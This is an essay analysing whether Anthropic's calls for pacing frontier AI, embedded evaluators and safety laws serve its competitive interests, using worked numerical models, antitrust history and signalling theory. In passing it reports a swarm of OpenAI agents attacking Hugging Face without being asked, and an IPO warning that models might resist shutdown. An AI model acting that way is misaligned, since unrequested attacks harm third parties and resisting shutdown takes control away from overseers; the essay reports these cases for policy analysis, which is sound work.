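Amodei's defence therefore fits the laws Anthropic had supported better than the bill it wrote, and how well it fits the bill depends mostly on the revenue and spending test. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei also responded to the criticism, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought his answer was better than Cimino's but still found the situation troubling. The changes Cimino promised would meet some of the objections from people who want stronger rules. Anthropic could also answer Sacks by adding two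 sentences to the definitions. One would restate the framework's revenue and spending test, and the other would count only the compute that a company has used itself. Adding them would do Anthropic almost no harm unless it was hoping to burden small rivals, so leaving them out of the revised bill would be real evidence for Sacks's charge.

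## Would slowing frontier development protect the leading companies?

The laws and bills described so far mostly cost developers money. Since September 2026, Dario Amodei has also asked for rules that would delay them, and even the richest developers are short of time. He calls this pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. A delay that binds only one company helps its rivals, but if it binds all of them, it may preserve their current ranking. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants pacing for that reason.

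### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors faster (recursive self-improvement). Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

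His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them most fully. The law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, not just when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Every frontier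 company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

The fourth principle, a speed limit, would make a developer that had trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Under the fifth, regulators could stop any model that passed a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei didn't say what the levels should be.

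A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Reece interprets Amodei as worrying mainly about how fast AI advances, and OpenAI as worrying mainly about how much smarter than people it gets. Limits on speed would affect competition between developers very differently from limits on capability relative to people.

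### A leader 90 days ahead

Suppose the leading developer finishes training a new model on day 0, and its rival finishes an equally good one on day 90. Each then uses its new model to help build the next one, which takes 120 days. Assume for now that a developer makes no progress on the next model while it waits.

| Who must wait 60 days | Leader's next model | Rival's next model | Leader's lead |
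|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 120 | Day 210 | 90 days |
| Only the leader | Day 180 | Day 210 | 30 days |
| Both | Day 180 | Day 270 | 90 days |
| Only the rival | Day 120 | Day 270 | 150 days |

A 90-day wait would wipe out the leader's lead if it bound only the leader, but a wait of any length that also bound its rival would leave the lead unchanged. Amodei similarly wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage reassures developers who fear losing their place, but critics object to it.

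The first assumption overstates the delay, because a developer can keep working with its older models while it waits. If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, the developer gets as much done during the 60-day wait as it would in 40 days with the new model. The wait then sets it back 20 days, and if only the leader has to wait, its lead shrinks only to 70 days.

A lead of 90 days is also worth less when everyone moves more slowly. The leader has the best model on the market three quarters of the time if a new generation comes every 120 days, but only half the time if one comes every 180 days. But both developers also train about two models a year instead of three, so if each model costs $1 billion, each saves about $1 billion a year. The leader may therefore gain less over its rival than the critics think, while both gain at the expense of customers, who get better models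 later.

Much depends on which models the law covers. Anthropic's voluntary rule applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used those words to mean the whole industry's frontier, the rival's model on day 90 would be exempt because the leader had already matched it. Only the leader would wait, and its lead would fall to 30 days. In the next generation, the rival would overtake it by 30 days and have to wait in turn, and the two would keep swapping places. If the law instead compared each model with the developer's own previous one, both would wait every time and their order would not change. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the principle as covering frontier models with greatly improved capabilities, which fits either version.

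OpenAI's idea of a ceiling would be worse for a leader than a uniform wait, because the leader would reach the ceiling first and stop, and the rival would catch up 90 days later. Amodei's fifth principle could instead lengthen the lead. If the leader already has the safeguards that a given level of capability requires, and the rival needs another 100 days to build them, the lead grows from 90 days to 190. A developer with an unusually large safety staff, as Anthropic claims to have, could gain more from this principle than from the speed limit. The rival could avoid the delay, though, by building its safeguards early.

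### Developers that the law doesn't reach

A law covering only American frontier companies would shrink their lead over everyone else, so a selfish leading company would not want that law on its own. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a Chinese developer is 240 days behind and gains 60 days with each generation, it catches up after four generations, or about two years.

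Amodei would pair the American rules with export controls on chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. If the chip shortage adds 60 days to each Chinese generation, the gap stays at 240 days. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes this package and his hope for an understanding with Beijing as two ways of dealing with the same cheap competitors. It has a point about the effect, because chip controls slow foreign rivals, which the safety duties alone can't do. The controls also have a security case that doesn't depend on anyone's profits, and it is hard for outsiders to separate that case from the commercial one.

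Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a common slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to control AI through "regulatory monopolies".

Open-weight models weaken a wait even if their makers obey it. If an American developer published a model's weights on day 0 and kept the model out of its own research for 60 days, everybody else could still use it in theirs. A law could prevent this only by postponing publication, which would delay an open-weight developer's distribution by 60 days while a closed developer could go on selling its model. What a law allows in the first 60 days after training therefore matters more to a company such as Meta than the length of the wait.

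Losing open models would hurt customers too. The American Conservative notes that Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July attack, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked that use.

Small American companies would be outside the law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework provided for a yearly review of which companies it covers and an eventual switch from compute to capability as the test for coverage. A startup below the threshold would gain 60 days on the leaders with each generation of models. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that rules aimed only at laboratories with "armies of lawyers" let the incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. That would happen only if the duties were too heavy for a newcomer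 that had just caught up. A waiting period wouldn't be, since it would delay a newcomer no longer than anyone else, but having to hire expensive evaluators might be.

### The cartel argument

Unlike Sacks, The American Conservative charges that the leading companies want to compete less intensely with one another. They spend enormous sums on training because each fears the others will overtake it. If they slowed down together, they could all spend less. The magazine notes that OpenAI and xAI are losing money and that Altman and Elon Musk both supported Amodei's call.

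The magazine's main precedent is the plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. It would have let trade associations keep prices up under government supervision, and would have covered only firms with at least 50 employees. The plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, which approved industry codes on prices, wages and output until the Supreme Court ended the scheme in 1935. The magazine also mentions railways that wanted every company's rates published so that none could secretly undercut the others. It compares this with Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would verify that every developer kept its commitments.

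The comparison with the railways holds in one respect, because cartels and safety agreements both break down if members can cheat in secret. But Swope's associations were to control prices, whereas Amodei's wait restricts how quickly products improve. Developers could still cut prices and sell as much access to their existing models as they like. Slower improvement can harm customers a great deal, and antitrust law protects competition in research. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls.

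Whether pacing would be legal depends on how the developers go about it. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts normally condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good. Asking the government for a law is another matter. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), trucking companies complained that the railways had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws against trucks. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't reach joint efforts to influence legislation, even when their purpose is to destroy a competitor. (Stigler's truck weights came out of an earlier round of the same quarrel.)

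Four years later, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* extended this protection to lobbying of executive officials, but the court refused to exempt a private agreement between a union and large mines to impose the same wages on other mines. Williamson's example of the industry-wide wage agreement came from this case.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may jointly ask Congress for a 90-day wait, whatever their motives. If they instead promised one another to wait 90 days, they would run a serious legal risk, and good intentions might not protect them. An engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Sharing test methods or accident reports would be much safer than agreeing on when to start a training run. The risk of setting standards through private bodies is somewhere in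 between. In 1988 the court allowed a maker of plastic electrical conduit to sue a steel conduit company that had packed a standards meeting with its own supporters to keep plastic out of the electrical code.

The developers know about the antitrust problem. In September Altman indicated that the major developers might soon agree to slow down, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut*. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. By November lawyers were offering advice, including Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

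A government official's presence would not make an agreement between developers legal. In 1940 oil companies argued that the government had known about their joint scheme to prop up petrol prices and had gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue, but private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses. Congress can grant an exemption, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which allowed medical suppliers to coordinate the distribution of protective equipment in 2020 under official supervision. If Congress or an agency imposes the wait, the developers need no agreement.

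This last route is also the safest for the public. A regulator can shorten a wait that turns out to be useless, while companies that save money by waiting have less reason to do so. An antitrust waiver for conversations between companies is easier to defend if it covers dangers, incidents and tests, and excludes prices, customers and release dates. Amodei says regulation is the most effective method, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as also wanting companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time. The cartel argument deserves the most attention during that period.

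### Who employs the evaluators?

If evaluators decide whether a developer has followed the rules, a developer with friends among them has an advantage. Dario Amodei gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as his example of an evaluator, and Anthropic agreed in October to let it assess the company's models and safety practices. The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, partly funds METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

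The magazine gives no amount or date for this funding. It also reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. METR has disclosed that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free model access and computing credits. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic, which is perhaps a more direct financial link than Karnofsky's marriage. None of this shows that METR treats Anthropic leniently, but a regulator would want to know about it before letting METR judge Anthropic's competitors.

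METR's published work doesn't settle whether it is independent of Anthropic either. In November it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The finding is alarming, but it supports Amodei's case for a speed limit. A report that embarrassed Anthropic without helping its campaign would be better evidence of independence.

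The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture's conflict of interest is clearer than METR's, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Accenture also has an interest in Anthropic's success because the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to large corporate customers.

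Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervision, but bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't replace one it finds too strict. His second principle asks for government or licensed testers, whereas the draft bill that leaked in October would have let evaluators certify themselves. An agency could go further by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a levy on the whole industry, so that no developer could choose its own evaluator or its rival's.

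Even an honest evaluator has trouble getting full access. thezvi writes that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything employees can see, because the laboratories have intellectual property to protect. A rival would worry more about its intellectual property if it thought the evaluator was close to Anthropic.

### Audits or lawsuits?

Erick Erickson, a conservative radio host, argues that audits favour large companies because they are a fixed cost, while liability scales with the harm a company does. He would therefore rather rely on the courts. He is right about the cost of audits, and the Accenture contract shows how large the difference could be. If the reported figure is right, Anthropic is paying $200 million a year. That is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 40% for one that takes in $500 million. A smaller developer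 would need fewer evaluators, but a law that required a similar number from every developer could keep newcomers out of the frontier, which a $1 million audit could not.

The second half works only up to a point, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing $1 billion of harm, for an expected harm of $10 million a year each. One can pay in full, so its expected annual bill is $10 million. The other is a small company with assets of $20 million, so its expected annual bill is at most $200,000. Liability does favour the small company, by fifty to one, but because the company's losses are limited to its assets, it also has very little incentive to be careful. Even large developers might be unable to pay for the damage that Amodei fears from a swarm of agents.

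Insurance could partly fix this. If the law required every developer to insure against $1 billion of harm, the small company would pay a premium closer to $10 million. Before setting the premium, the insurer would want to know how dangerous the model was, and would probably send an auditor.

Lawsuits also have fixed costs. A startup may spend as much as Google to defend a case, even if it wins. Under ordinary negligence law, the harmed party must also show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A careful developer may therefore owe nothing for a large harm, and a careless one may avoid liability if nobody can prove what went wrong. Audits produce records that help courts decide such cases.

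In the November essay, Amodei asks for both audits and liability. In the passages that thezvi quotes, he writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability or shield companies that comply from lawsuits, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. He also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. So he isn't offering audits in exchange for immunity, as some may have suspected, and his position matches Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois liability bill. Keeping liability doesn't remove Erickson's objection, because a company that must also be audited pays for both, but exempting small companies from the audits while leaving them open to lawsuits removes most of it.

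### What Anthropic has given up so far

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough by January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

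When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei calls these measures experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them. If a law made every developer wait 60 days, it would add 60 days for Anthropic's rivals and 46 for Anthropic, so equalizing the wait would gain Anthropic at most 14 days relative to its rivals per model generation.

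Six weeks is nearly half of a 90-day lead, and Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it probably sets progress back by less than six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that he admitted smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the delay. On the earlier assumption about research speed, the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back about five days per model.

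Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders can verify neither measure, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work during the 14 days. But it accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The article is more sceptical about how much Anthropic gave up. Anthropic released new versions of its models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some newer models until it is better at detecting misuse, which may cost it more in sales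 than the training delay.

Other critics point to Google. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last one leads an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker also quotes a joke that Google might have achieved recursive self-improvement just as Amodei wanted the government to stop it. A slowdown could make Google take longer to catch up. If Google gains 15 days on the leader with each generation, it needs six generations to close a 90-day gap. That takes about two years with a new generation every 120 days, and about three if a wait lengthens that interval to 180 days.

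But the dates don't fit this well. Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September, a month before those releases, when Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. If Google had already passed Anthropic, a uniform wait wouldn't help Anthropic, because it would preserve Google's lead. And if the two were level in November, a delay that Google doesn't share would put Anthropic up to six weeks behind.

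## How much should a developer's stake count when its policy advice is judged?

Even if Anthropic would profit from a slowdown, Congress would still have to decide whether a slowdown is a good idea, and the profit is little evidence either way. The profit matters more when Anthropic asks people to believe something they can't check.

A locksmith who tells you that your back door doesn't shut may want to sell you a lock, but you can check the door yourself. If he says that local burglars have a secret tool that opens every lock except his, you have only his word for it, and his motive is a good reason to doubt him.

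Some of a developer's claims are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can read SB 53 and see that it spares companies with revenues below $500 million most of its duties. But when a developer reports that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, few outsiders can repeat the test. It is also hard to check an open-weight developer's claim that a rule would force it to stop publishing models, since only the developer knows what it would do.

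A self-interested motive doesn't make a proposal wrong. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, but phasing them out has still helped the ozone layer recover. A company's stake is a reason to discount its testimony and to ask what it has left out, because a company can mislead people by selecting which true facts to present.

### What support for a law reveals about motive

Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be profitable for 200 firms. Half are sincere and would support it even at a loss, and half are self-interested and would support it only for profit. If 90 of the sincere firms and 80 of the self-interested ones support the law, then 90 of the 170 supporters, or 53%, are sincere. Someone who thought a firm equally likely to be either kind before it spoke should hardly change their mind when it supports the law.

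Now suppose the bill contains a clause that would cost the firms money, and 60 of the sincere firms support it but only 10 of the self-interested ones do. Then 86% of the 70 supporters are sincere. This is an example of Bayes' rule, under which evidence should change a belief only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than the other.

| What the firm does | Likelihood if sincere | Likelihood if self-interested | Belief in sincerity, starting from 50% | Belief in sincerity, starting from 10% |
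|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a law that profits it | 90% | 80% | 53% | 11% |
| Supports a clause that costs it | 60% | 10% | 86% | 40% |
| Declines to support that clause | 40% | 90% | 31% | 5% |

The last column shows why David Sacks and Anthropic's admirers can disagree about the same conduct. A person who starts 90% sure the company is self-interested should still think so, though less confidently, after seeing it support a costly clause.

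A self-interested firm may also support a clause for show if the clause would cost it little. If 40 of the self-interested firms would do so, support for the clause raises the probability that a firm is sincere only from 50% to 60%. Anthropic's proposal to exempt small companies from SB 53 is weak evidence of sincerity for this reason, because few of those companies compete with Anthropic and exempting them costs it little.

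When a firm opposes a law that would cost it money, it reveals almost nothing about whether it believes its own objections.

### Advice from someone who wants a different answer

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker, wants a somewhat different decision and can say anything without penalty. They found that the decision-maker can believe the adviser about broad ranges but not about exact facts, and that the ranges get broader as their interests move further apart.

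Suppose the danger from a new type of model is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and the best law for the public is exactly as strict as the model is dangerous. A developer knows the danger but wants the law to be 10 points stricter than that, because strictness hurts its rivals. If a legislator believed the developer's exact figures, it would overstate the danger by 10. If she subtracted 10 to compensate, the developer would overstate it by 20.

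At best, the developer can credibly tell the legislator whether the danger is below or above 30. She then sets the strictness at 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the developer wants a strictness of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it never gains by lying. The legislator's typical error (the root mean square) is about 18 points, compared with 29 without advice.

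If the developer wanted the law to be only 5 points too strict, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, and her typical error would fall to about 13 points. If it wanted the law to be 25 or more points too strict, she could learn nothing from its advice.

The size of a developer's stake matters, and it differs from law to law. Anthropic has little to gain from current state laws, so its advice about them deserves more weight than its advice about a licensing system or a slowdown, either of which might protect its position.

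The direction of the stake matters too. In the example, "the danger is low" narrows the range to 30 points, while "the danger is high" narrows it only to 70. A developer that wants strict laws is therefore more informative when it says a model is safe. A legislator would learn more from a warning by Meta, which has fought strict rules, than from the same warning by Anthropic.

Crawford and Sobel assume that nobody can check what the adviser says. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts look at facts that a party can hide but can't fake, such as a test result that others can verify. If the legislator understands the developer's interests and knows what evidence it could have, she can learn everything from it by assuming the worst about anything it doesn't show her. A developer that wants a strict law would show her a danger score of 30, because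 she would otherwise assume a score close to 0.

A more trusting legislator might assume an undisclosed score is average, and the developer would then hide every score below 50. She would need a second party with the opposite interest to reveal the low scores. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties can make up for a decision-maker's lack of knowledge only if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

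Hearing from rival AI developers often won't give legislators all the evidence they need. Meta and Anthropic want opposite things from a rule on open weights, so a legislator who hears both will probably learn most of what matters. But all developers would like less liability, and none of them has a reason to volunteer evidence for more of it. Developers also can't reveal the results of tests on their rivals' unreleased models, because they don't have those results.

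### How the industry reaches policymakers

The best-known study of industry influence on American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, found more concern about weak rules than about rules that keep competitors out. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, asking what the industry wants and how it tries to get it. They approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

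| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to the status of executives and engineers | 7 |
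| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three interviews mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted it. One said that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", and the other said that developers weren't yet making enough money from their products to think about protecting themselves from competitors. The second reason is out of date. A former congressional staffer came closer to Sacks's view, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

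Most of the experts didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, naming Andreessen Horowitz among the companies whose accusations seem to serve their own interests. Such accusations can be an effective lobbying tool. In Boston, according to research the paper cites, the claim that taxi companies had captured their regulator helped justify deregulating the business for newcomers such as Uber.

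Seventeen interviews can show which channels of influence experts worry about, but not how much any channel changes the law. The researchers didn't choose the experts at random, and they interviewed them before any American state had passed a frontier safety law.

The proposed safeguards would mostly reduce the need to rely on what companies say. Governments and civil society would employ more technical experts, and academics, think tanks and auditors would have funding from outside the industry. Public-interest groups would get access before a bill is drafted, while the issue can still be framed differently. Officials would face stricter limits on moving into industry jobs, and independent reviewers would check new rules. Companies and officials would also have to disclose more about their contacts with each other, though most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough.

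If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, it should show up in the comments that federal agencies invite on proposed rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length.

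Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four, while a university comment of that length cited between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more laws and government documents than their members did.

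More than half of the 779 organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all such citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses act as advocates who rely on their status and experience, while civil society groups act as honest brokers. Their data don't establish this, because they didn't record what each comment argued for, and an advocacy group can cite thirty sources that all support its side. Their "business" category also covers far more than AI developers. The finding is still useful to an official reading these comments, because an unsourced claim is the kind that Crawford and Sobel would tell her to discount.

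### Five tests of a company's advice

It is easiest to start with each clause's net effect on the company and on its rivals, since judging a bill only as a whole would hide differences between clauses. In Anthropic's draft federal bill, the low compute threshold would burden small competitors if it had no revenue test, while the court procedure for blocking models would protect every developer. Both clauses might suit Anthropic, but only the threshold could give it an advantage over other developers.

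A company that believes its public statements should say much the same in private. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Outsiders rarely hear the private version, but a share prospectus is a good substitute, because its readers care about profit and the company can be sued for misleading them.

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is mostly consistent with the company's public statements. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve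 AI, the same process that Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down. Anthropic also told investors that any slowdown would have to be industry-wide, which matches Amodei's public call for coordination. A month later, Anthropic nevertheless delayed its own next model.

Anthropic supports laws that require developers to report serious incidents quickly, but Trump administration officials have complained that it was slow to report its own, according to Emarat Al Youm's *أنثروبيك" تحذر المستثمرين من استهداف إدارة ترامب لها* (2026). If the complaint is true, this would be a more awkward inconsistency, but the officials are in a dispute with the company, so their word needs checking too.

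In the Bayesian example, a company's behaviour is most informative when it takes a policy position that could cost it money. Anthropic did so when it opposed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits, since losing a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could cost it billions of dollars.

Legislators can also offer an amendment that keeps a bill's safety benefit but removes the company's advantage, and see whether the company still supports the bill. Adding the revenue and spending test to Anthropic's draft would do this, and Anthropic has promised a revision. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53, but leaves out Anthropic's hesitant support for SB 1047 after it was amended. Most of the changes Anthropic asked for in SB 1047 would have lowered its rivals' costs too, so they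 are better evidence that it wanted a softer law than that it wanted an unfair one.

The last test is whether people without a stake agree. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, led the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments. It treats AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons as serious risks, so Anthropic isn't the only source for the claim that these dangers exist. But the report doesn't endorse any particular bill, so each bill needs its own independent judges, who can be hard to find. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a circle of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

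### The same tests for the opponents

Andreessen Horowitz does badly on some of these tests. Weaker state laws would save money for the AI companies it has invested in, so readers can't infer its motives from its opposition to stronger ones any more than they can infer Anthropic's from its support for SB 53. The firm publicly spoke for startups, but its letter against SB 1047 did not mention its stake in OpenAI.

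The firm's main objection was that the $100 million threshold wouldn't protect startups. California later added a revenue threshold that protects them much better, but a committee that the firm helps to fund still campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which also spared most startups. This suggests that startups weren't the firm's only concern. Its motive could still be innocent, because it also objects to having different laws in different states, which an exemption for startups wouldn't address.

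OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, probably because they expected it to hurt them more than it helped them. This casts doubt on critics' claim that the bill would entrench the largest developers. If the critics were right, both companies opposed a law that would have benefited them, and they deserve the same credit that Anthropic gets for opposing the Illinois bill.

The opponents' case looks stronger when judged by whether people without a commercial stake agree with it. EleutherAI and Mozilla shared Meta's worry about open models but had much less money at risk. A legislator could reasonably take that worry seriously while ignoring Meta's lobbyists.

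### What Anthropic's positions cost it

Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration looks like strong evidence of sincerity, since a company interested only in profit would hardly provoke its own government. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*), but said it expected to keep funding political groups and speaking out. It also warned of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* quotes this warning and notes that the filing doesn't establish that the government has begun any such action.

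Companies have reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over omissions. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common, though Anthropic's took up 93 of 335 pages. But some of the damage had already happened. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) lists the President's February order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the export restrictions behind the June suspension of its best models.

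Not all of this happened because Anthropic supported safety laws. Emarat Al Youm traces the Pentagon's label to Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the export restrictions to failed talks about AI risks. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic will give up business for a principle, but only indirect evidence about why it supported SB 53.

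Anthropic's reputation may offset some of these costs, but its benefits are harder to measure. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* credits Anthropic's governance and published safety research with making Claude attractive to regulated industries. That is an investment firm's opinion, and the same page reports that Claude handles about half of large companies' AI coding work, which suggests that customers may simply buy it because it codes well. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. If he is right, customers care about quality first. Recruits may care more about reputation, since Amodei has said that some joined because of Anthropic's safety practices.

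Anthropic's politics don't seem to have deterred investors. By 30 June, after the Pentagon's label and during the dispute over export restrictions, the company had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. Investors may have tolerated its opinions because its revenue was growing so fast, so these figures don't show that they paid extra for its caution.

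Research on whether companies benefit from taking political positions is mixed. In one experiment from Bondi, Burbano and Dell'Acqua's *When Not to Talk Politics in Business*, people thought better of a company that took a popular position on a fairly uncontroversial issue than of one that kept quiet. The effect was stronger when the company backed its position with money. AI safety rules are popular with voters, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for them. Fisch and Schwartz (2024), two law professors, argue that taking positions often backfires on companies, sometimes catastrophically, but they are writing about issues unrelated to a company's business, and AI safety is central to Anthropic's.

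By a rough calculation, if Anthropic's reputation for safety raised its sales by just 1.4%, it would make up for one three-week suspension of its best models every year. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year, and on the assumptions used earlier, such a suspension puts about $900 million of sales at risk. Nobody knows whether the reputation's true effect on sales is above or below 1.4%, so we can't conclude from the backlash that Anthropic's positions lose it money overall.

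Anthropic's persistence is better evidence. By October it knew that its positions could hurt it, and it could have gone quiet at no expense, but it told investors that it would carry on. A self-interested company might do the same if it thought its reputation was worth more than good relations with the government. But Anthropic's founders don't have to choose the most profitable option. thezvi explains that a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters after the company goes public.

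### Grading companies on their advocacy

The best-known grades for AI companies come from the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict AI regulation. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven developers using evidence on 33 indicators, and Anthropic came first with a C+. One indicator was each company's record on proposed safety regulation, including which bills it had supported or opposed.

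The index doesn't account for self-interest, so a developer that supported a law purely to hurt its rivals would get the same credit as one that supported it against its own interests. That is sensible if the aim is to reward companies for helping good laws pass, but it makes the grade a poor guide to how much to trust a company's testimony. The institute also isn't neutral about what counts as a good law.

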